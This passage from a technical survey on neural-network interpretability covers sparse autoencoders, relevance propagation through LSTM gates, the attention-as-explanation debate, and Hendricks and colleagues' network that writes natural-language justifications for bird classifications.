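Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$, $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. Some versions instead keep only the $k$ largest entries. In the example, the autoencoder can rebuild $(0.7, 0.7)$ from one unit of "cupcake", for a penalty of 1, or from 0.7 of "dog" and 0.7 of "car", for a penalty of 1.4. The lower penalty favours "cupcake", which is correct most of the time, but a photograph of a dog in a car could produce the same responses and also be encoded as "cupcake".

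Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mainly on language models, and there is still little work on CNNs. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies them to InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), whose layers split into parallel branches. It reports progress on understanding how the branches specialise and gives examples of superposition across several layers, but leaves an account of the whole network to future work. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) agrees that autoencoders can disentangle a CNN's features, but argues that two layers are too few to distil a dense layer accurately. It instead builds sparsity into the CNN from the start. This avoids the reconstruction error but cannot be applied to an existing classifier.

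For vision transformers, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each recovered feature as a hypothesis and requires a controlled intervention to test it. That seems the right standard for CNNs too. A sparse autoencoder gives cleaner candidates to name, but people still tend to name them from the images that activate them most, so a name can again fit only the strongest responses. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found that, in a language model, attribution methods that agreed with each other about the important features agreed poorly with the effects of changing those features directly.

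## Attributing a recurrent network's output to earlier inputs

A recurrent network reads its input in order, so an early word can affect the output by many routes. In "not a good film", the word "not" changes the hidden state, which affects how the network processes "a", "good" and "film", and each of those steps changes the state again. An attribution method has to trace all of these effects back from the last step to the first. The methods for images still apply in principle, because unrolling a recurrent network gives a deep network with one layer per word. In practice, the depth weakens the gradient. LSTMs also multiply signals together, and layer-wise relevance propagation's rule for weighted sums does not cover these products.

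### How an LSTM updates its memory

At each step, an LSTM computes three gates and some new content $g_t$ from the current word $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gates then control the memory $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$:

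$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so each memory cell has its own gate values.

A plain recurrent network has no such memory, and its gradient shrinks quickly. In the toy network for "a red eye", with $U = 0.8$, the derivative of one state with respect to the previous one is $0.8(1 - h_t^2)$. If the state stays at 0.8, the derivative is about 0.29 at each step, and the product over ten steps is about 0.000004. In an LSTM, old memory enters the new memory through a sum, so along this route each step multiplies the gradient only by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9, about 35%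 of the gradient is left after ten steps.

The gates reintroduce saturation, though. A gate whose input is 5 has a value of 0.993 and a derivative of only 0.007. The word that opened this gate gets almost no gradient through it, even though closing the gate would erase the memory.

### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

A person can interpret the contents of some memory cells. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of each cell. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the source code, they found cells that tracked comments, the condition after "if" and indentation depth.

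The quotation cell kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned to do this on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. Their gate measurements are consistent with this, as some cells had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9 and so kept their contents for long periods.

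The LSTM also predicted *War and Peace* better than a model that used only the previous 20 characters, with a loss of 1.082 compared with 1.195. It did better on special characters that depend on distant context. The network therefore uses distant information, but this does not show that it uses the cells that people can interpret. Testing that would require switching a cell off, as with the units of a CNN. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, add that most of the cells could not be interpreted, and that it is unclear how the interpretable ones combine to produce a prediction.

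### Passing relevance back through a gate

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to LSTMs by adding one rule. When the network multiplies a gate by a signal, the signal gets all of the product's relevance and the gate gets none. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the sum it feeds into.

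Take a memory cell that held 2, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and new content of −0.4. Its new value is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 1.8 - 0.2 = 1.6$$

If the cell has a relevance of 1.6, the two terms of its sum might receive 1.8 and −0.2. Each term is a gate multiplied by a signal, and the rule gives all the relevance to the signal. The old memory therefore gets 1.8, the new content gets −0.2, and the two gates get zero. The program then divides the −0.2 between the current word and the previous hidden state, which together produced the new content. The 1.8 becomes the relevance of the cell at the previous step, where the program repeats the procedure.

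*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) shows that in a simplified LSTM, the relevance of an earlier word contains the product of all the forget gates since that word. With gates of 0.9, content from 20 steps back keeps 12% of its original weight, and with gates of 0.99 it keeps 82%. A faithful method should show this decline if the network has in fact lost the word's content.

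The 2017 paper tested the rule on a classifier that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The classifier combined two LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards. When Arras and colleagues ranked all the words in the test sentences by their relevance to "very positive", LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous". The top ten by squared gradient included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". Squared gradient is a weak baseline for this test because it is never negative and so cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

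The relevance LRP assigned to a word also depended on the words that followed. For the class "very negative", the "n't" in "isn't funny" counted as evidence for the class, while the "n't" in "don't waste your money" counted against it. The second result may be faithful to the network even though it looks wrong for such a negative phrase. A network that has learned that negation softens "waste" would treat the phrase this way.

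### Evidence that acts only through a gate

Giving the gate nothing is a choice, and researchers have tried others. One alternative divides the relevance in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal, another in proportion to their absolute values, and a third in half. The table applies all four rules to the two products in the example cell, with the gate's share first:

| Rule | 0.9 × 2, relevance 1.8 | 0.5 × (−0.4), relevance −0.2 |
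|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 and 1.8 | 0 and −0.2 |
| Proportional | 0.56 and 1.24 | −1.0 and 0.8 |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.56 and 1.24 | −0.11 and −0.09 |
| Equal halves | 0.9 and 0.9 | −0.1 and −0.1 |

The proportional rule treats a product as if it were a sum. In the second product, the gate and the signal add up to only 0.1, so the rule splits a relevance of −0.2 into two numbers that are much larger in magnitude and nearly cancel.

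Arras and colleagues also built a task on which signal-take-all fails. An agent moves left and right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag count toward the reward, which comes at the end. They trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict the reward from the sequence of events. It learned to store whether the agent had the moneybag, and used this to open the input gate for the coins. In the sequence they show, signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional rule and the equal split both gave relevance to the moneybag, although a little relevance remained inside the cell.

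Suppose the agent collects the moneybag and then three coins. An ideal version of the network adds $1 \times 1$ for each coin and predicts 3. The first factor is the gate that the moneybag opened. Signal-take-all gives each coin 1 and the moneybag 0, even though the reward would be 0 without the moneybag. Splitting the relevance into equal halves gives each coin 0.5 and the moneybag 1.5, which are also the Shapley values. A word such as "not" can similarly change how much of the next word enters the memory. A relevance of zero may mean that a word did nothing, or that it acted only through gates.

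### Separating a phrase from its context

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced, handles gates by keeping track of interactions. The user picks a phrase, and the method divides every hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The term $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ comes from everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. The method splits the memory in the same way. At the last step, the logits are $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, and $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score.

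To divide a product, the method first has to write each gate as a sum of contributions from its inputs. The functions $\sigma$ and tanh are curved, so an input's effect depends on which other inputs are already present. Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders of adding them, as the Shapley value does. For two inputs this gives

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\Big]$$

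With $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which sum to $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. Once the gates are written as sums, multiplying them out gives separate terms. Those that involve only the phrase go into $\beta$, and the rest go into $\gamma$.

Consider "not good" in a made-up cell where positive values mean a positive review. Reading "not" leaves −0.5 in the memory, and a constant term holds the forget gate at 1. The new content from "good" is 1. The input gate is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, where the 0.9 comes from "good" and the constant term, and the −0.8 comes from "not" through the hidden state. The final memory is

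$$-0.5 + (0.9 - 0.8) \times 1 = -0.4$$

"Good" alone scores 0.9, "not" alone scores −0.5, and "not good" scores −0.4. The words' separate scores add up to 0.4, so the interaction between them contributes −0.8. LRP with signal-take-all would assign −0.5 to the old memory and 0.1 to the new content, which doesn't show that "not" suppressed "good".

On a real review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, removing words one at a time, and an earlier decomposition method all failed to show that "favorite" is positive. Whether that is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Contextual decomposition scores what a phrase contributes on its own, while removing a word measures its effect in the sentence, where "favorite" may well help make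 the review negative.

Murdoch and colleagues also compared the word scores with the weights of a simple classifier that ignores word order. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews it was 0.52, within the other methods' range of 0.34 to 0.56. This is a questionable standard, because an LSTM uses the order and context that the classifier ignores. The two parts of each state add up to the whole, but *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method only approximates a word's effect, since contributions interact in ways that no sum can fully capture.

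### A comparison with a known answer

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested attribution methods on arithmetic because nobody knows how much credit each word in a review deserves. An LSTM read a sequence of random numbers, two of which appeared in a separate input slot, and had to add those two or subtract the second from the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to these two numbers. The credit for each should also rise in step with its value, or fall in step with it for the number being subtracted. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell.

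On addition, gradient-times-input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and LRP with signal-take-all all passed, with correlations above 0.999. The other LRP rules failed. On subtraction, only two methods passed. The table gives the subtraction results and the results of a second test, in which the researchers removed up to three words from each film review:

| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal −1) | Share of credit on the two numbers | Word removal |
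|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% | 66 |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% | 92 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 97 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% | 15 |
| LRP, absolute values | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% | −1 |
| LRP, equal halves | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% | −3 |

Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the network uses its gates to store which came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition failed because saturated gates are hard to write as sums. Occlusion probably failed because the network was trained only on inputs with two marked numbers and responded unpredictably when one was missing.

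In the word-removal test, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring words from correctly classified reviews. The results measure the drop in accuracy on a scale where removing random words is 0 and occlusion based on the class probability is 100. Signal-take-all did about as well as occlusion, even though occlusion measures nearly the same thing as the test. It also needs much less computation, with one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion and contextual decomposition need a pass for every word. When the researchers took misclassified reviews and removed the words that counted most against the correct class, signal-take-all scored 49, contextual decomposition 36 and gradient-times-input 31.

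These results made signal-take-all the standard choice for LSTMs, but three of the four researchers who ran the comparison had also invented the rule. They also tested it on an LSTM with a single memory cell, whereas real LSTMs have hundreds. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, by the same group, reports that signal-take-all did worse on the arithmetic when the LSTM had more cells. It suggests that such networks may also use gates to store the numbers, which is the moneybag problem again.

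Arras and colleagues then used signal-take-all to examine how the review classifier handles negation. In 213 two-word phrases like "not good", the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word had −1.4. In phrases like "very good", the intensifier had 1.1 and the positive word 4.5, both towards "very positive". The maps also helped explain why the classifier misjudged the favourable sentence "it never fails to engage us", in which "fails" had strong relevance and "never" had hardly any.

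### A language model choosing between "is" and "are"

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tested signal-take-all on a larger scale, using a language model with two layers of 650 units. After "The keys on the table", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Hao started the backward pass from the difference between the two verbs' logits, so that an input word's relevance measures how much it contributed to the model's preference for the correct form.

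For simple sentences such as "The senators laugh", the model chose the right verb form every time, but the subject had the largest relevance in only 65% of cases. In sentences such as "The officers that the parents hate laugh", the model was right 69% of the time and the subject had the largest relevance in 16% of cases. Across the sentence types, the two percentages correlated at 0.65. Hao concludes that the model finds the subject but makes mistakes when it cannot tell the subject from another noun.

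But much of the remaining relevance went to "the", which has the same form before singular and plural nouns. The model may still have had a use for the word, because a capitalised "The" nearly always starts a sentence, so the next noun is probably the subject. When Hao capitalised the first word, accuracy on sentences such as "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs" rose from 65% to 84%. The model therefore does use "The" in some sentences, but this does not confirm that LRP assigns it the right amount of relevance.

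### The dispute over attention weights

Many recurrent classifiers seem to come with an attribution built in. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe the usual form of attention, which gives each hidden state a weight and passes on the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{W \cdot h_t}}{\sum_i e^{W \cdot h_i}}, \qquad h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Attention weights are all positive, so they do not show which class a word supports. They add up to 1 and so look like shares of credit, but they apply to hidden states, which already mix several words. In the toy network for "a red eye", the state is 0.76 after "red" and 0.80 after "eye". Putting 90% of the weight on "red" and 10% on "eye" gives the classifier a weighted average of 0.764. Swapping the weights reverses the attention map, but the classifier gets 0.796, which is nearly the same.

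Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for this effect in trained LSTM classifiers. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. The correlations were stronger in simpler networks that did not mix neighbouring words. They then kept the rest of each network fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and argued that an attention map with such alternatives cannot be the reason for the output.

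In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. It usually did not. They also removed weights one after another until the class changed. This often took more removals when they started with the largest weights than when they followed an order based on gradients. Attention was therefore a noisy guide to importance, though large weights did tend to matter more than randomly chosen ones.

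Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for every text, which no single trained network would have produced. They trained complete alternative networks to match the original's outputs while using different attention, and found this harder than searching text by text. When they replaced the learned weights with equal ones, accuracy hardly fell on some datasets, so attention contributed little there and its weights could not explain much. They also tested each set of weights in a simple network that reads each word without its context. The original weights helped it more than equal weights or those of the alternative networks, which suggests that they reflected something about which words matter.

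The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. If a different set of attention weights gives the same output, the original set is not the only possible explanation, but the network may still have used it. Serrano and Smith's test is closer to what a user wants to know, because it changes the network in question and examines the result. Their results suggest that a large attention weight is a reason to test whether the output depended on a word, but is not enough to conclude that it did.

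### Time series

Recurrent networks also process series of measurements, such as a patient's hourly heart rate and blood pressure. An attribution then has to identify both the hour and the measurement. Ismail and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated data in which they knew which measurements carried information at which times. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers on these data and applied attribution methods based on gradients, Shapley values and occlusion.

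In general, the methods did not reliably find the informative entries, though they tended to be better at finding the right time step than the right measurement within it. Ismail and colleagues proposed a procedure that handles the two separately. It masks one time step at a time and records how much the attribution map changes. It then does the same for individual measurements at the time steps that mattered, and multiplies the two results. This improved the maps, but it requires computing a new map for every masked entry.

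### Newer recurrent designs

Gates still make attribution difficult in more recent networks. State-space models update their memory as $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, and in the model Mamba the coefficients $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input, so they act as gates. *MambaLRP* (2024), by Jafari and colleagues, treats these coefficients as constants during the backward pass, which amounts to assigning all the relevance to the signal.

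The xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, includes cells that divide the memory by a running total of the input gates. Suppose the first word has content 1 and an input gate of 1, the second has content 0 and an input gate of 3, and the forget gate is 1. The memory is 1 and the total is 4, so the cell outputs 0.25. Without the second word, it would output 1. The second word therefore reduces the output by three quarters, but signal-take-all would give it no credit.

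Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) applied signal-take-all to networks that track contacts between people over time. These networks store a memory for each person in a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. In one experiment they simulated a disease among 500 people with 20 contacts per time step, and trained a network to predict who was infected. It was 81.6% accurate, and the best possible accuracy was about 84%. Because they had generated the data, they knew the likely chains of infection.

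In the example Xiong and colleagues show, their method ranked every contact in the most likely chain among its top 20. Occlusion, gradient-times-input and a method designed for such networks found at most the last few contacts. A version of their own method that ignored the recurrent memory did just as badly, so the improvement came from following relevance back through the memory. No method found the less likely chains. The researchers consider this reasonable because the network needs only one chain to predict the infection.

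## Training a network to write a reason for a bird label

Attribution methods mark the pixels, units or words behind an output, but a person still has to interpret these. Programs have given reasons in sentences since the medical diagnosis systems of the 1970s. Many such programs followed rules or filled in templates, and some needed experts to supply the reasoning. Hendricks and colleagues instead trained a network to write sentences about bird photographs, which they believed was the first deep network to justify image labels in natural language.

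Each sentence the network writes should be both image relevant, meaning that it describes what is visible in the photograph, and class relevant, meaning that it mentions what distinguishes the species. An accurate description of the photograph can still fit several species, and a definition of the species can mention a feature that this bird lacks. For example, "a red spot on its head" is true of many downy woodpeckers but not all. An explanation should mention the red spot only when the species tends to have one and the photograph shows it.

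### From photograph to sentence

The system starts with Gao and colleagues' bilinear CNN, which classifies 84% of the CUB photographs correctly. The sentence generator takes 8,192 image features from the CNN's second-to-last layer, along with the species the CNN predicts. It consists of two LSTMs, one stacked on the other, and draws one word at a time:

1. The first LSTM receives the previous word as a list of 1,000 numbers, or a start marker if there is no previous word, and outputs a new list.
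2. The second LSTM receives that list, the image features and a vector for the species, and outputs the probabilities from which the program draws the next word.

The generator writes a sentence such as "this is a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and a black crown", but never the word "because". The program then uses a fixed template to put a phrase such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because" in front of the sentence, which presents it as a reason.

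To make the species vectors, Hendricks and colleagues trained another LSTM to describe photographs and averaged its hidden states over all the training sentences for each species. Each vector therefore summarises how people described that species. Hendricks and colleagues expected this to help with ambiguous details, such as whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow. The vector also lets the generator mention a red eye without any evidence from the photograph.

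### Learning the words people used

The generator learns from the descriptions that Reed and colleagues collected. Each training example has a photograph $I$, its species $C$ and one worker's sentence. At each step the generator receives the words the worker had written so far and has to predict the next one. For a sentence with the words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the relevance loss adds up the usual $-\log p$ over all the words:

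$$\ell = -\big[\log p(w_1 \mid I, C) + \log p(w_2 \mid w_1, I, C) + \dots + \log p(w_T \mid w_1, \dots, w_{T-1}, I, C)\big]$$

The loss for a batch, $L_R$, is the average of $\ell$ over its sentences. If the worker wrote "red" and the generator gave that word a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to the sentence's loss. If the generator gave it a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.30.

Hendricks and colleagues printed this formula without the minus sign. Training minimises the loss, so using the formula as printed would make the workers' words less likely. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and Hendricks's doctoral thesis, *Visual Understanding through Natural Language* (2019), repeat the formula. Both also call it the standard cross-entropy loss, which has the minus sign, so the mistake is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the program.

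This loss gives every word equal weight. In "this is a black bird with a red eye", "a" counts as much as "red", although of the two only "red" helps identify the species. The generator also learns to mention features about as often as people do, and people leave many out. For example, bronzed cowbirds have striking red eyes, but not all the workers mentioned them.

### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

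Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for class relevance, which applies to the whole sentence because single words rarely identify a species. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird.

The reward for a generated sentence $\tilde{w}$ comes from a separate network, a single-layer LSTM that reads only the sentence and estimates the species:

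$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

This sentence classifier learned from the workers' sentences. It names the right species for 22% of new sentences, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that its accuracy is low because many descriptions are vague, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings". Specific sentences can score very high. One worker's description of a mostly black bird with a little red and yellow in its wing scored 0.99 for red-winged blackbird.

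The sentence classifier learns from human sentences before the generator trains, and then stays fixed. The generator is therefore rewarded only for wording that the classifier already associates with the species. If both trained together, the classifier could learn to associate an arbitrary phrase with a species, and the generator would be rewarded for using it.

The generator minimises the two parts together, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the reward:

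$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w} \sim p(w \mid I, C)}\big[R_D(\tilde{w})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all sentences the generator might produce. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, since even a 1,000-word vocabulary gives $10^{30}$ possible ten-word sentences. The program samples sentences instead, but backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling step. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the sampled words unchanged and occasionally swaps one word for another, so the reward has no useful derivative with respect to the weights.

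REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, avoids differentiating the reward. The average is a sum over sentences of $p(\tilde{w})R_D(\tilde{w})$. The reward for a given sentence doesn't depend on the generator's weights $W$, so only $p$ changes with them. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can replace $\nabla p$ with $p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_W \sum_{\tilde{w}} p(\tilde{w}) R_D(\tilde{w}) = \sum_{\tilde{w}} p(\tilde{w})\, R_D(\tilde{w})\, \nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})$$

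The right side is again an average over sentences, so the program can estimate it from samples. For each sampled sentence, the program uses ordinary backpropagation to calculate how to make that sentence more likely, then multiplies the result by the reward.

### One update with two sentences

Suppose the generator has written "this is a black bird with a" for a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, and can continue only with "pointy beak" (probability 0.8) or "red eye" (probability 0.2). The program samples each sentence once, and the sentence classifier gives the generic "pointy beak" sentence a reward of 0.05 and the "red eye" sentence a reward of 0.60. All these probabilities and rewards are invented.

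For a softmax, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the chosen word's logit is $1 - p$, and for any other word it is minus that word's probability. Multiplying by the reward gives the change each sentence contributes to the two logits:

| Sampled ending | Reward | Derivative for "red" | Change to "red" | Change to "pointy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pointy beak" | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
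| "red eye" | 0.60 | +0.8 | +0.48 | −0.48 |

With $\lambda$ and the step size both set to 1, averaging the two rows raises the logit for "red" by 0.235 and lowers the logit for "pointy" by the same amount. The probability of "red eye" rises from 0.20 to 0.29.

The relevance loss can counteract this. If the worker who described this photograph wrote "pointy beak", the loss adds 0.2 to the logit for "pointy" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit for "red". The net change for "red" is only 0.035, and the probability of "red eye" rises to just 0.21. $\lambda$ therefore determines how far the generator departs from the way people describe birds.

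The generator would sample "pointy beak" four times out of five, so the average change to "red" is $0.8 \times (-0.01) + 0.2 \times 0.48 = 0.088$. Differentiating the average reward gives the same number, $(0.60 - 0.05) \times 0.2 \times 0.8$. A single sample can still move the generator in the wrong direction, because even the generic sentence has a positive reward and becomes slightly more likely when sampled. Hendricks's thesis cites later captioning work that sought a better baseline, a typical reward that is subtracted first so that only sentences with higher rewards become more likely.

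Neither reward in the table depends on the photograph. If a branch had hidden the cowbird's eye, "red eye" would still have received 0.60. Only the relevance loss connects the sentence to the image, and it does so indirectly, by training the network to use whatever predicts the workers' words. The species vector can predict many of those words by itself.

### Scores for the full model and its variants

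Hendricks and colleagues trained five models to find out what the photograph, the species and the reward each contribute. The description model receives the photograph but not the species. The definition model receives the species but not the photograph, so its input is the same for every bird of a species. A third model has the photograph and the reward but not the species, and a fourth has the photograph and the species but not the reward. The full explanation model has all three. The conference version of the paper adds a definition model trained with the reward.

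Two metrics, METEOR and CIDEr, measured image relevance by comparing each generated sentence with the workers' sentences for the same photograph. METEOR matches single words and accepts synonyms. CIDEr counts shared phrases and gives rare ones more weight, so matching "red eye" adds more to the score than matching "this bird".

To measure class relevance, they calculated the generated sentence's CIDEr score against all the workers' sentences for the species, and called this class similarity. They also ranked all 200 species by their similarity to the generated sentence and recorded the correct species' position as the class rank. The best class rank is 1, and guessing would average about 100. The scores cover only photographs the CNN classified correctly, though the trends were the same for all photographs.

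| Model | Photograph | Species | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Bird watchers' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | No | No | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | No | Yes | No | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | Yes | Yes | No | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | Yes | No | Yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
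| Definition with reward | No | Yes | Yes | 28.6 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 15.5 | Not tested |
| Full explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model has the best score in every column. For a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the description model generated a sentence about a nearly all-black bird with a short pointy bill, which is correct but fits many species. The full model generated "a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak". The full model's average class rank was 13.12, so on average about 12 other species still matched its sentence better than the correct one did.

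The sentence classifier recognised the species from 59.13% of the full model's sentences and 22.32% of the description model's. The lower figure is about the same as for human sentences. The reward worked as intended, but Hendricks and colleagues call this comparison unfair because some of the models were trained to raise this score. The full model also receives the predicted species as an input, so it can write a sentence that identifies the species without having to recognise the bird.

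### How much the photograph contributes

The definition model scores slightly higher than the description model on image relevance, although it never receives the photograph. This surprised Hendricks and colleagues, but it is probably because birds of the same species look much alike, so a typical sentence about the species matches what people wrote about most of its photographs. A good image relevance score is therefore weak evidence that a generator used the image.

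Comparing the other rows gives a better estimate. Without the reward, adding the photograph to the definition model raises CIDEr by only 0.9 and worsens both class scores. With the reward, it raises CIDEr by 5.0 and improves both class scores. The label was already correct for every scored photograph, so this gain probably reflects how the individual bird looked. Hendricks and colleagues' examples are consistent with this. The full model's explanation for one downy woodpecker mentioned a red spot on the crown, while its explanation for another, without a visible spot, described a black and white striped head. The definition model's explanations mentioned the spot both times.

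The explanation-discriminative model is not given the species label, but the 8,192 image features it receives still contain information about the species. The CNN's final layer predicts the label from the same features and is correct for 84% of photographs. The model could therefore learn to recognise the species from the features and then write what people usually say about it.

The reward has the largest effect on image relevance, even though it does not take the image into account. It raises CIDEr by 7.9 to 12.0 points, depending on the model, perhaps partly because CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases, which the reward encourages. The reward also changes how sentences begin. Hendricks and colleagues print sentences from all five models for seven photographs. Every sentence from a model trained without the reward begins with "this bird", while 13 of the 14 from models trained with it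 begin with "this is a". Some of the gain in CIDEr could come from settling on common wording, which would not make the sentences describe the photograph more accurately.

### What people made of the sentences

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five models' sentences for 91 randomly chosen photographs by how well they explained the species. The full model had a mean rank of 2.78, where 1 is best and 3 is the average over the five models. The definition model came second with 2.92. The description model was fourth with 3.11, but it is described as second in the text of the paper's first version, from March 2016. The conference version corrects this error.

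The full model's lead of 0.14 in mean rank is too small to show that it is better than the definition model. If the bird watchers had ranked the sentences at random, the difference between two models' mean ranks over 91 photographs would have a standard error of about 0.23, or about 0.17 if both bird watchers had ranked every photograph independently. The bird watchers may therefore have found a sentence written for the species about as good as one written for the individual bird.

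The experts ranked the explanation-discriminative model last, at 3.22, although it beat the description model on every automatic measure. This may be because its training encourages specific details without supplying the species, so the model gets some of those details wrong. For the bronzed cowbird, it correctly mentioned the red eye but added a white beak. The differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

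A second test used 200 photographs, one per species. Five online workers read a generated sentence and chose which of two photographs it described. Hendricks and colleagues counted a photograph as identified if at least four of the five workers chose it. This happened for 56% of the explanations and 52% of the descriptions. Random choices would reach that threshold about 19% of the time, so both kinds of sentence helped. The difference between them is eight photographs, which chance could easily produce.

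### Descriptions in place of reasons

None of the training sentences explains a label. Hendricks acknowledges in her thesis that the descriptions, written by people who were not bird experts, are "not necessarily explanations". The generator therefore has no examples of people giving a red eye as a reason for calling a bird a bronzed cowbird. It learns what people say about such birds, and the reward makes it favour the details that help another network identify them.

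Rewarding sentences that a classifier can match to the correct species is a reasonable way to get justifications without paying experts to write them. A feature that separates one species from others is often what a bird watcher would mention. But the classifier responds to any wording that goes with a species, including habits of the workers who described it. Hendricks and colleagues considered using field guides as another source, but noted that someone would have to match the guides' vocabulary to the workers'.

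Later researchers collected actual justifications. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018) introduced two datasets of human explanations, one for recognising activities and one for answering questions about images. A person might justify "road biking" by noting that the cyclist is on a road instead of a mountain path. A generator can be trained on these examples, but they give people's reasons for an answer, and a network may have reached the same answer in a different way.

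The bird generator has little information about the CNN's reasons. It receives the CNN's features and predicted label, but not the weights that turn the features into logits. If the CNN's final layer gave more weight to the lake and less to the eye but still predicted "western grebe" for the same photograph, the generator would receive the same inputs and assign the same probabilities to the words it writes.

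### Giving the generator the wrong species

The first version of the paper includes an experiment that separates the influence of the label from that of the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues took photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and had the generator explain each one under all three labels. Six of the nine sentences therefore justified a wrong species. The sentences for each label had this in common:

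| Label supplied | In all three sentences | In only some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore oriole | A black head | An orange body, an orange beak |
| Cliff swallow | A white belly or breast | A black throat, a brown wing, a red throat |
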